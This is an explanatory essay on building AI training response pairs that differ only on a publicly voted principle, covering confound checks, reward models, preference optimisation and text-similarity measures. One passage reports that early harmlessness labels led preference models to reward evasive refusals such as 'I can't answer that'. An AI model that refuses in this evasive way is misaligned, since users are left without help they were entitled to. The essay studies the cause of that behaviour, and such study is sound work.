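# Checking that two AI responses differ only on the intended principle

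## What a response pair is for and why it has to be checked

Some AI developers have begun to ask the public how their systems should behave. Participants vote on short statements, and the ones they endorse become principles, such as "The AI should say when it is unsure." A principle like this is of limited use for training because the common training methods work from examples of behaviour. Designers therefore write a response pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, one that follows the principle and one that does not. A person, or sometimes a language model, chooses between them, and the choice goes into the training data as a preference label.

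The label is evidence about the principle only if the two responses differ on what the principle prescribes and match in every other respect that could sway the choice. Two natural answers to the same question rarely meet that condition, because one is usually longer or warmer, and either difference may determine which response the person chooses.

### From a vote to a training example

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step from public vote to model in a project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The team recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant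 entries, leaving 275 statements.

To choose among these, the team split the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus". The score is the estimated chance that a random member of the first group agrees, multiplied by the same chance for the second group. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The cutoff fell there because the team took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the 95 principles in Anthropic's existing "constitution". Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) reports that the finished public constitution has 75 principles.

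The team then reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses, because the training procedure needs principles in this form. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the procedure, which Huang and colleagues followed exactly. A language model writes two responses to a prompt. A second model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random and the two responses marked (A) and (B), and completes the phrase "The answer is:". The developers take the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to A and to B and rescale them to sum to one. The two resulting numbers, say 0.8 and 0.2, are the preference label. The public votes on the statements, and the feedback model does all the labelling of pairs by principle.

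These pairs came from a single set of harmful prompts, and nobody wrote the pairs with a particular principle in mind. Huang and colleagues also used the prompts for a comparison model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and they concede that prompts tailored to the public principles might have produced more relevant pairs. Under one public principle, for example, the feedback model should prefer the response that is less prone to state things without being highly confident that they are true, which is similar to "say when you are unsure". Suppose that principle is drawn for a pair of responses that both refuse to help with a burglary. Neither refusal is more confident than the other, but the feedback model still returns a probability for each, based on differences that have little to do with confidence.

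Writing pairs for each principle helps avoid such mismatches and makes up for how little a vote on a bare statement reveals. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) compared two constitutions that software had compiled from human feedback. The software built the first from preference labels alone. For the second, it also used the reasons people had written for their choices and their general statements about what AI should do. When 51 people saw both constitutions whole, 41 preferred the second for their own use and 10 the first; for governing AI across the US population, the split was 40 to 10. When another 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time on a five-point scale of personal agreement, the gap nearly disappeared, with principles from the first averaging 4.57 and those from the second 4.44.

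Bell and colleagues report no significant difference on six of the seven further qualities they asked about, such as clarity and feasibility. However, their own intervals exclude zero on two of the seven, fairness and faithfulness, and both differences favour the constitution that lost the head-to-head vote. They conclude that the composition of a constitution matters beyond its individual parts. Part of the explanation is probably that most people agree with most sensible principles, so the averages bunch near the top of the scale. Either way, a vote for "The AI should say when it is unsure" doesn't settle how often the AI should say so or in what words. People can judge that better from actual responses.

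### The pesto pair

For that principle, a prompt might ask how long opened pesto keeps. Response A is "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge." Response B is "Opened pesto keeps for about five days in the fridge, but I'm not certain. Check the jar."

A participant who wants the AI to admit doubt will vote for B. A participant who has no view about doubt but thinks "Check the jar" is sensible advice will also vote for B. B is also longer, at 17 words to A's nine, and someone may find it friendlier. All of these people produce the same preference label, B over A.

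The target attribute is the property that the principle prescribes, which here is the admission of doubt. The advice, the extra length and any other differences between A and B are off-target differences. A designer could remove some of them without changing the admission of doubt, but others come with it.

### What training does with the label

One common way to train on preferences starts with a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r. (Anthropic's papers call this a "preference model".) The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that response B is preferred to response A as σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If B scores 1.2 and A scores 0.2, the predicted probability that B is preferred is σ(1), about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high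 probability to the choices people made.

The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes this process in five steps. The fourth matters most here because it produces the reward model, which can score any response to any question. What the reward model learns from responses about pesto will therefore affect its scores on subjects that no participant considered.

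Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward model gives d points for an admission of doubt and a points for advice to check something, and that nothing else counts. Then r(B) − r(A) = d + a. The label constrains only this sum, so a reward model with d = 1 and a = 0 predicts the pesto vote as well as one with d = 0 and a = 1. But if a user asks when a museum closes, the first model scores "Six, I think, but I'm not sure" higher, while the second scores "It closes at six. Check the website" higher, even though that answer may have the same unhedged confidence that voters objected to.

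A larger dataset doesn't solve this problem by itself. If doubt and advice always appear together, a thousand pairs still determine only the sum d + a, however many people label them. The designer needs pairs in which one appears without the other. Real reward models are neural networks and don't add up points this neatly, but the ambiguity in the data is the same.

The other common method, direct preference optimisation, does without a reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, give the quantity that training tries to make small. For the pesto pair it is

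−log σ(β[log π(B) − log π(A) − c])

where π(B) is the probability that the language model, given the prompt, would write the whole of response B, c is a baseline taken from a reference version of the model, and β sets the scale. Training lowers this quantity by making B more probable relative to A. But the log-probability of a response is a sum over its successive words, and the words of "Check the jar" enter that sum on the same terms as the words of "I'm not certain". The formula has no place for the reason behind the vote.

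Sana and colleagues applied the method to PRISM, a public dataset of conversations in which people scored replies from many chatbots. They paired any two replies with different scores, then judged the trained models against the 75 principles from the American consultation. Such pairs may work well enough for studying whose ratings should count, which was their question, but they are weak evidence about a single principle because replies from different chatbots differ in many ways at once.

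Anthropic's researchers suspect that they once made this mistake. In early work, they asked crowdworkers which of two responses was more harmless. A stock reply such as "I can't answer that" is harmless but evasive, and the researchers write in *Constitutional AI* that the labels probably favoured evasiveness and taught their preference models to reward it. They reached this explanation afterwards, and they mention that the wording of their question may also have been a cause. In later comparison tests, they told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful harmless response to an evasive one.

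It is also risky to guess from the text of two responses why an annotator preferred one. Bell and colleagues give a pair in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one because, according to their note, the shorter one asked the user to rephrase "in English", which came across as dismissive and a little snarky. Someone guessing from the text alone would point to the longer response's extra detail.

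### Two checks, and what consultations have published

A designer can run two checks on a pair before anyone votes on it. A target check tests whether the two responses differ on the target attribute; experimental psychologists call this a manipulation check. For the pesto pair, the designer could show both responses to people who did not write them and ask which one admits doubt. Nearly everyone should pick B. A confound check tests whether the responses also differ on something else. The designer could ask the same people which response gives more advice, or which sounds friendlier, and hope that neither is a clear winner.

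The pesto pair would easily pass the target check but fail the confound check. Changes that help a pair pass one check can make it fail the other. The quickest way to make a response unmistakably unsure is to add more cues, but each added phrase is another possible reason to prefer that response. If B differed from A only in the word "about", the confound check would turn up almost no other differences, but the pair would fail the target check because many readers would miss the hedge.

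The main text of Huang and colleagues' paper reports neither kind of check, which is unsurprising because nobody designed the pairs around single principles. Researchers at Meta came closer in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the project behind Community Alignment, a large public dataset of preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among four short responses to each of 60 everyday prompts. One response was a model's default answer. The team picked the other three by hand to cover both poles of a value dimension, such as traditional and secular-rational values, and a balanced position between them. They looked for sets in which the responses were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. The second criterion is an informal check for confounds, based on the team's own judgment.

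The team also built a judge by prompting a language model to pick which of two responses leaned further towards a given value. Depending on the language, its choices matched the hand labels 80 to 84% of the time for traditional against secular-rational values, and 88 to 91% for survival against self-expression values. The team ran this comparison to validate the judge, which they needed for scoring other models' output. The figures can also serve as a rough target check, because a reader other than the designers recovered the intended difference far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. But where judge and label disagree, the judge may have misread a good response or the response may fail to express its value, and an accuracy figure cannot separate those cases. The judge's instructions also named and defined the value dimension, and a reader without that hint might have noticed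 some other difference first.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the responses on considerations other than the chosen values. They describe how they wrote, labelled and quality-checked the responses, but report no systematic test of that possibility. For the dataset itself, which has 233,319 comparisons, they ran attention tests in which only one of the responses was relevant to the prompt, and they removed more than 350 annotators who failed repeated quality checks. These measures catch careless annotators, but a careful annotator who prefers long answers would still pass them.

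These are only two projects, and other consultations may have published their own checks. The Meta dataset does at least allow some checking for confounds afterwards, because annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The paper quotes one annotator who gave two reasons for a single label: the chosen response offered measured advice, and it recognised that children develop at their own pace.

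## What it means for two responses to differ only on the principle

A designer can improve the pesto pair by deleting "Check the jar" from response B. The two responses are then "Opened pesto keeps for about five days in the fridge, but I'm not certain" and "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge." The version with the doubt is still five words longer, and some readers will find it less knowledgeable. Removing those differences too would mean removing the admission of doubt. "Nothing else differs" therefore needs a more exact meaning before anyone can check a pair against it.

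### The response that would settle the matter

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, a method for measuring what reward models respond to, write a response as

Y = Y(W, Z, ξ)

W equals 1 if the response has the target attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Z stands for the properties that an edit always leaves alone, such as topic and language, and ξ (xi) stands for those it may disturb, such as grammar. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, it nearly always corrected the typos as well, so spelling belongs to ξ when GPT-4o is the editor.

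In an ideal pair, W changes from 0 to 1 while Z and ξ stay as they are. In a real pair, response A is Y(0, Z, ξ_A) and response B is Y(1, Z, ξ_B). Now imagine a further response M = Y(1, Z, ξ_A), which has B's target attribute and matches A in everything else. If r is how much a participant likes a response, then

r(B) − r(A) = [r(M) − r(A)] + [r(B) − r(M)]

The first bracket is the effect of the target attribute, and the second is the effect of everything else the edit changed. Suppose a participant would give 2 points to A, 2.5 to M, and 4 to the original B, which includes the advice about the jar. B scores 2 points higher than A, but only half a point of that comes from the admission of doubt.

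M would be a better comparison for A than B is, so the designer's job is to write M or something close to it. But changing the target attribute means changing words, which also affects other properties, and for some principles M can't exist.

### Latent treatments

Anyone who rewrites a text to change one property may change others without noticing, a problem political scientists have met in experiments that use texts. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer call a property of a text a "latent treatment" if researchers can manipulate it only by changing the text. Examples include the negativity of a campaign advertisement and an admission of doubt.

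Randomly assigning people to texts doesn't solve this, because it balances the readers and not the texts. Fong and Grimmer show this with invented figures for the effect of negative advertisements on turnout. Among advertisements that discuss policy, turnout is 50% without an attack on the opponent and 39% with one. Among those that don't, it is 40% without an attack and 35% with one. If the two kinds of advertisement are equally common, an attack lowers turnout by 8 points on average. But if three-quarters of the negative advertisements leave policy out and two-thirds of the others discuss it, mean turnout is 36% after negative advertisements and 46.7% after the others, a gap of 10.7 points. The extra 2.7 points come from the difference in policy content, even when readers are randomly assigned.

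The comparison is safe if the other properties are unrelated to the target attribute across the set of texts, or if they don't affect the outcome. A single pair of responses can't meet the first condition, because any other property that differs between A and B always varies with the target attribute. The comparison is then safe only if the responses have no other differences, or if those differences matter too little to change the choice.

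Fong and Grimmer point out that no study could satisfy their conditions for every conceivable property, because one can always invent a property that nearly coincides with the target attribute. In the pesto pair, for example, only one response contains an apostrophe, though that difference is no cause for concern. They advise concentrating on properties that are conceptually distinct from the target, common in the texts and plausibly related to the outcome. For a response pair, these include length, warmth, advice and apparent expertise. Choosing these properties takes judgment, and a pair can pass every check and still differ in some way that nobody thought of.

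### Entailed and incidental differences

The second obstacle is that M may not exist, so off-target differences fall into two groups. A difference is incidental if a writer could remove it while keeping the target attribute, and entailed if removing it would also remove the target attribute. The practical test is to give a writer the pair and ask for M.

"Check the jar" is incidental, since the response expresses doubt just as clearly without it. The word "about" is probably incidental too, because someone can give an approximate figure and still be sure of it.

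"Be concise" is the clearest case of a principle that entails another difference between the responses. A wordy partner for response A might be "When it comes to opened pesto, the answer to your question is that it keeps for five days, provided that you store it in the fridge." That is 26 words against nine, with the same facts. The principle entails a difference in length, because a response can't be as concise as the short one and as long as the long one. It doesn't entail a difference in content, since the short version leaves nothing out. If a designer pairs nine words with 300, the gap is far wider than the principle requires, and the excess is incidental.

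The same distinction has a mathematical form. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, estimate the effect of one attribute by comparing texts with and without it while holding the distribution of all other language the same. They need what statisticians call overlap:

0 < P(W = 1 | the rest of the text) < 1

Overlap requires that the attribute have some chance of being present and some chance of being absent, whatever the rest of the text is like. If a response to a question about pesto is 300 words long, it has no chance of being concise, so overlap fails. The same is true of any entailed difference.

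"Say when you are unsure" is harder to sort, because a response can express doubt with or without extra words. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on how people judge AI reasoning, made hedged, neutral and confident versions of a text by swapping words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", and checked that length did not become a confound. Similarly, "Opened pesto might keep for five days" has the same number of words as "Opened pesto will keep for five days". However, "might" can be taken as a remark about pesto, and a participant who wanted the AI to *say* that it is unsure may not count it. An explicit admission adds a few words unless response A also gets a statement about certainty, such as "and I'm quite certain". The pair then compares stated doubt with stated confidence, rather than with no statement about certainty. Whether the extra words are entailed depends on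 which comparison the designer wants.

Tone needs the same care. A response that admits doubt about the five days can't sound fully confident about them, but it needn't sound timid. "My best estimate is five days, though I can't confirm it" expresses doubt briskly. An apology or a string of maybes would add a difference that the principle doesn't require.

A response that follows "Do not take political sides" has to leave out the verdict, but it can otherwise be as full as a partisan one. Declining to answer removes more content than the principle requires, because a response can also be neutral by being balanced. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) compared AI responses on 20 political issues and found that a balanced response most often won the highest equal approval from both sides. Any loss of content beyond the verdict is therefore the designer's choice.

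Differences that the principle entails aren't a defect in the same way as incidental ones. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. The paper studies the effect of the two together, which it calls the natural effect, because the effect of optimism without positive emotion may be hard to interpret. The same reasoning applies to consultations. If a developer trains a model to be concise, its users will get shorter answers, so their preference for shorter answers is relevant, but they won't necessarily get advice to check jars.

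There is an obvious temptation here, which is to call every awkward difference entailed. A failed attempt to write M shows only that one writer failed, so the attempt should go to someone other than the pair's author. A difference that survives several attempts can stand as entailed until somebody finds a way around it. (Designs that separate a principle from an entailed difference belong with the remedies for failed pairs.)

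### When supporters of a principle disagree about its meaning

All this assumes that everyone agrees on what W is. Suppose two people both voted for "The AI should not take political sides", and a designer shows them two responses to the question "Should my city cap rents?" Response C is "Yes. A cap would help current tenants stay in their homes." Response D is "A cap would help current tenants stay in their homes, but it could discourage building."

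One voter thinks that not taking sides means giving both sides, so she sees the clause about building as the target attribute. The other thinks it means giving no verdict, so he sees the missing "Yes" as the target attribute and the clause about building as extra information that a writer could delete. If the designer deletes it, the response becomes "A cap would help current tenants stay in their homes", which the first voter will call slanted. Both voters would say that D follows the principle and C doesn't, so the target check won't reveal their disagreement. Someone will discover it only by asking them what else differs.

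Scholars also haven't settled whether neutrality depends on intent, effects or people's reactions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, for whom neutrality may mean that a state does nothing *intended* to favour a particular comprehensive doctrine. It also notes that a neutral stance in an international conflict often has the effect of benefiting the stronger nation. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* defines a neutral response as one that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. It also found that people who strongly disagree on an issue often agree on what makes a good AI response, so these definitions may differ less in practice than in theory. Still, two people can approve of the same response for different reasons, and a designer needs to know those reasons to decide which clause to cut.

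Some evidence on how often readings of a principle diverge comes from language models. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) gave different models the same principles, which software had derived from preference data. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. A single model run twice agreed with itself about 80% of the time. A model's inconsistency with itself could therefore account for most of the disagreement between models, but the remaining eight points or so suggest that they read some principles differently. People may differ more or less than models do. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that people differ substantially in how uncertain they think a given hedge sounds.

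A designer can't remove the disagreement but can say which reading of the principle a pair tests. Fong and Grimmer ask researchers for a "codebook function", a rule for deciding from the text alone whether the latent treatment is present. For the rent pair, the rule might be "gives at least one consideration on each side" or "makes no recommendation". The clause about building is part of the intended difference under the first rule but incidental under the second. The resulting preference label is evidence about the reading used in the rule, and perhaps not about what every voter endorsed.

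### What readers infer from the text

Two responses can leave readers with different beliefs about things neither response mentions, even with an agreed rule and closely matched wording. Survey researchers call the absence of this problem information equivalence. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) defines two versions of a scenario as information equivalent if switching between them doesn't change a person's beliefs about the background.

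Their main experiment asked 3,080 Americans about a hypothetical country that was developing nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly described the country as a democracy or not, then asked whether participants would support using force against it. They also asked what participants believed about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. The basic version mentioned none of these features, yet the democracy label shifted average beliefs about all ten. People told that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Lower support for an attack might reflect any of those beliefs.

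As Dafoe and colleagues had predicted, the shifts occurred because participants drew on what tends to go together in the real world. A designer can likewise check a response pair by asking what usually accompanies the target attribute in ordinary life. For example, people who say they aren't certain are, on the whole, more likely to be wrong, and they may also be more honest or less expert.

There is evidence that readers take a hedge as a sign that an answer is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges only to an AI system's mistaken turns. On a 100-point scale, ratings of the system's apparent confidence on those turns fell by 50 points, and ratings of its correctness fell by 17. Readers had good reason to lower their ratings, since those turns were wrong. But when the researchers placed hedges according to the system's own uncertainty, some were misplaced,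 and those also lowered the correctness ratings. So a participant who prefers the plain pesto answer may not object to admissions of doubt and may just think the plain answer is more likely to be right.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways of preventing such inferences. Asking participants to treat the scenario as general, rather than about a specific country, had no visible effect. Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the shifts in beliefs about those and closely related subjects, but beliefs about other subjects still shifted substantially. In the most effective version, a gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived, so that democracy continued, or died, so that the army took over. Because the regime seemed to depend on chance, participants had less reason to infer anything else from it.

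These remedies work poorly for an admission of doubt. Adding "The label on the jar gives this figure" to both responses would keep beliefs about accuracy the same across them, but "The label on the jar gives this figure, but I'm not certain" is an odd thing to write. Telling participants that a coin toss decided which response admits doubt would stop them from inferring lower accuracy, but it would also defeat the point of the admission, because a hedge that carried no information about accuracy would be useless to a reader. Lower perceived accuracy is therefore an entailed difference, even though neither response mentions it. An inference that the AI is unfriendly is not entailed, and better wording might prevent it.

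### The standard

Experimenters have often neglected to check for confounds. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found any awareness of the problem with background beliefs in only 14%. Marketing researchers have had advice on confounding since Perdue and Summers published *Checking the Success of Manipulations in Marketing Experiments* (1986). Khan (2011), in *Validation in marketing experiments revisited*, credits them chiefly with showing how to run manipulation and confounding checks before and during an experiment. Social psychologists have often failed to check even that a manipulation changes what it is meant to change. Chester and Lasko, in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, examined 348 manipulations from a leading journal's 2017 issues and found that the vast majority were created for the study at hand and not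 validated beforehand. According to *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, 48% of them had no support beyond looking right, and only a third came with a manipulation check.

More manipulation checks wouldn't be enough. *Making inferential leaps* (2022) goes as far as to argue that such checks are at best uninformative and may weaken the test of a hypothesis, and recommends examining how specific a manipulation is and trying to cast doubt on rival explanations. That is too harsh for response pairs, where a failed target check is a good reason to throw a pair away. But the standard has to cover off-target differences as well. A pair meets it if:

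1. The target attribute differs. The designer has written a rule for deciding whether a response has the attribute, and people who did not write the pair can tell which response has it.
2. Every incidental difference on a stated list is smaller than a bound that the designer fixed in advance.
3. The designer has listed the entailed differences, including what readers are likely to infer, and reports the preference label as a judgment on the target attribute together with them.

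The second part asks for a bound because exact equality is unattainable and, for most properties, unnecessary. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the error that comes from ignoring some properties of a text:

|estimated effect − true effect| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

Here σ grows with the error in predicting readers' reactions, and ν grows as the attribute becomes easier to guess from the rest of the text. C_Y represents how strongly the ignored properties are tied to readers' reactions, and C_D represents how strongly they are tied to the target attribute. The formula applies to estimates from many texts, but its form is a useful guide for pairs. Because the terms multiply, two responses can differ a good deal in a property that hardly affects people's choices without doing harm, but a property that people care about needs a tight bound. The researcher has to choose C_Y and C_D, so the limit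 is only as good as those assumptions. A designer's bounds are also only as good as the assumptions behind them.

Bounding the difference within each pair isn't enough for a whole training set. If the response that follows the principle is slightly friendlier in every pair, each gap may be harmless on its own, but the reward model can learn to favour friendliness from the consistent pattern. The designer should therefore also bound the average difference across the set. The method for testing whether a difference is below its bound should be worked out with the pilot ratings.

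For the pesto pair, the designer might settle on "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge" and "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge, but I'm not certain." The rule for the target attribute is that the response states its own uncertainty. The incidental list might contain advice, friendliness and the storage time given, each with its bound. The entailed list contains four extra words, less confidence in the five-day figure and a lower apparent chance that the figure is right. If most participants choose the plain answer, the designer can report that they preferred it to an admission of doubt with those consequences, but not that they object to admissions of doubt in themselves.

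## Length, edit distance and other measurements of the text

A program can measure some off-target differences before any person or judge model reads the pair, and four such measurements are common. They take little time or computing power, and anyone who repeats them gets the same numbers.

The word-count difference is the number of words in one response minus the number in the other.

Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Some researchers count edits to characters and others to words or tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), so figures from different papers are often on different scales.

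Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both responses, divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores word order, so "Eat the pesto, not the jar" and "Eat the jar, not the pesto" have a similarity of 1.

The log-probability difference between responses A and B is |log π(B) − log π(A)|, where π is the probability a language model gives to a response. Direct preference optimisation uses these two log-probabilities, and a designer can compute them with any language model.

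### The pesto pair, measured

The table compares each version of response B with response A, "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge", ignoring case and punctuation. The original response B adds eight words to response A. The repaired version drops "about" and "Check the jar". If some readers then miss the doubt at the end of the sentence, the designer might also put "I think" at the front. The last row shows a mistake a careless writer might make.

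| Second response | Extra words | Word edits | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Opened pesto keeps for about five days in the fridge, but I'm not certain. Check the jar." | 8 | 8 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| "I think opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge, but I'm not certain." | 6 | 6 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge, but I'm not certain." | 4 | 4 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
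| "Opened pesto keeps for fifty days in the fridge." | 0 | 1 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

The last pair looks best on all three measures. It also contains no admission of doubt, and its advice could make somebody ill.

The log-probability difference depends on the model, so the figures here are invented. Suppose each added word lowers the natural logarithm of the response's probability by 2 and doesn't change the other words' probabilities. The original B is then 16 below A, and the version with "I think" is 12 below. If the model gives "five" a 10% chance at that point in the sentence and "fifty" a 0.1% chance, the last pair differs by log 100, or about 4.6. This is the smallest difference, so the last pair again looks best.

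Log-probability also partly measures length, because it is a sum over tokens and longer responses have more of them. A designer can use regression to remove the part that length predicts, as *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) does to check for this effect in a similar sum. After the correction, most of the paper's per-answer results moved by no more than 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but one fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

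None of the four measures distinguishes a harmless word from a crucial one. An easy supplement is to list the numbers, names and negative words that appear in only one of the responses. For the last pair, that list would contain "five" and "fifty", so a reviewer would presumably notice the difference.

### Whether small edits help training

Small edits should help because they leave fewer differences for training to pick up. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this with four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. For the first, called CLAIR, a small Llama model answered each prompt and GPT-4-turbo minimally revised the answer to improve it, with the revision used as the preferred response. For the second, the Llama model answered twice and GPT-4-turbo picked the better answer. The third used answers from other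 models, which a judge model had already compared. For the fourth, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response from scratch.

The team then trained the Llama model on each dataset with five training methods and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The gains below are in percentage points and come from the best of 18 checkpoints in each run, which inflates all of them.

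| Dataset | Jaccard similarity (%) | Character edits | Gain with the best method | Gain with direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer (CLAIR) | 43.11 | 1,108 | 7.65 | 0.55 |
| Two answers from the same model | 39.06 | 1,258 | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| Answers from other models | 18.05 | 1,203 | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| Stronger model from scratch | 24.35 | 1,607 | 2.45 | −5.00 |

The first and last rows give the fairest test of small edits, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response in both. Revising beat writing from scratch by a wide margin. Its advantage over two answers from the same model is less certain, because it depends on a training method that the team introduced in the same paper and reverses under direct preference optimisation. On a later version of the test, the best gains were nearly equal, at 5.95 and 5.35 points. The two datasets were also fairly close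 in word overlap.

The measures in the table also rank the pairs differently. The answers from other models share the fewest words, but they differ by fewer character edits than two answers from the same model. Shorter responses could explain this, since a short text has fewer characters to change. Dividing each edit distance by the length of the longer response makes the distances easier to compare.

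Even the revised pairs share only 43% of their combined vocabulary, so asking for minimal changes doesn't guarantee them. In one example from the paper, the revision corrects the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which a pair about accuracy doesn't need.

The 43% figure is the word overlap between the two answers, and it does not show why one was preferred. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites it as the similarity between "intended and actual attributions", which would measure whether the intended difference caused the preference.

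Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, try to reward small edits without rewarding empty ones. Their score for a pair is

DCRM = [σ(r_Δ) − 0.5] / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1)

Here r_Δ is a reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other response, e_Δ is the edit distance in tokens, p_Δ is the log-probability difference, and σ is again the logistic function. A pair scores well if a small change in the text produces a large gap in reward.

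Huang and Goyal trained small models by direct preference optimisation on datasets with different average DCRM scores. They measured the gain in each model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. The correlation between average DCRM and this gain was 0.59, compared with −0.51 for edit distance alone, −0.55 for log-probability difference and 0.43 for reward gap, so the full formula improves only modestly on edit distance. These correlations are between datasets and don't show that the score can identify a single bad pair.

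In a more practical test, Huang and Goyal chose new pairs from a pool of existing responses, taking the pair with the highest DCRM for each prompt. The length-adjusted win rate rose in all six comparisons, by between 0.05 and 4.5 points. They admit that the comparison with the largest gain isn't strictly fair, because the original dataset had one response from each of two models, while the new pairs could be drawn from several responses. When they removed the reward gap from the formula, the win rate in one setting fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, not far above the model's 12.6% before this training. Without that term, the method picks nearly identical responses, which give the model little to learn from.

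For a consultation, r_Δ is the weak point. A general reward model may well give points for "Check the jar", and the formula then counts the advice as a desired difference. The formula can also give the wrong pair a higher score. With a reward gap of 1 in every case and the invented log-probabilities above, the original pesto pair scores 0.231/25, or about 0.009. The pair with "five" and "fifty" scores 0.231/6.6, or about 0.035, because a one-word change has a large effect on quality. A designer using the formula should replace r_Δ with a score for the target attribute, which requires a classifier, a judge model or human readers.

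### An audit of rewritten posts

Researchers who study readers' reactions sometimes check their texts this way too. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite each of six human-written posts under four different prompts. They compared the 48 rewrites with the originals on eight metrics: word count, special characters, punctuation, paragraphs, line breaks, proportion of capitals, sentiment, and type–token ratio (distinct words divided by total words).

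They also measured cosine similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings should have similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two texts' directions, and it is 1 if the directions are identical.

On average, the rewritten posts had 42% more words, 92% more paragraphs and 97% more special characters. The type–token ratio rose by 0.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.861. Joos and colleagues concluded that the rewriting changed the posts' form but left their content largely intact.

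Judging by the paper's own results, a cosine similarity cutoff strict enough to catch invented ideas would probably also reject many faithful rewrites. One of the four prompts was to insert an idea that wasn't in the post. Posts rewritten under that prompt more than doubled in length, but their average similarity was still 0.826, compared with 0.884 under the plain instruction "Refine this post." Similarity varied more among the six original posts, whose averages across all the prompts ranged from 0.819 to 0.925.

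The type–token ratio also looks steady partly because averaging hides opposite changes. It fell by 5.5% under the prompt that asked for a new idea and rose by about 3.5% under two others. If several writers or models produce the response pairs for a consultation, the designer should therefore report the measurements separately for each writer or model and for each principle. Even then, a non-significant difference wouldn't show that the texts were the same, for reasons discussed with the pilot ratings.

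These differences didn't predict readers' reactions. Across the 48 posts, the correlation between the change in word count and ratings of trustworthiness was −0.07, and only 26% of participants said they had relied on length. But participants saw the posts one at a time, and Joos and colleagues expect larger effects when readers compare posts side by side, as people who label response pairs do.

### Predicting the labels from length alone

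In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents side by side. A language model had written the documents at three intended levels of quality, and each comparison paired documents from different levels. The lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. That document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a program that only counted words would have recovered the intended labels almost perfectly.

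To find out how much length had influenced the lawyers, the team reversed it. They kept each top-quality document, of length w_E, and generated a new version of the weaker one, whose original length was w_B, aiming for

T = 2w_E − w_B

words. If the better document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400, so the gap stayed the same size and changed direction. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. The share of choices that went to the top-quality document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

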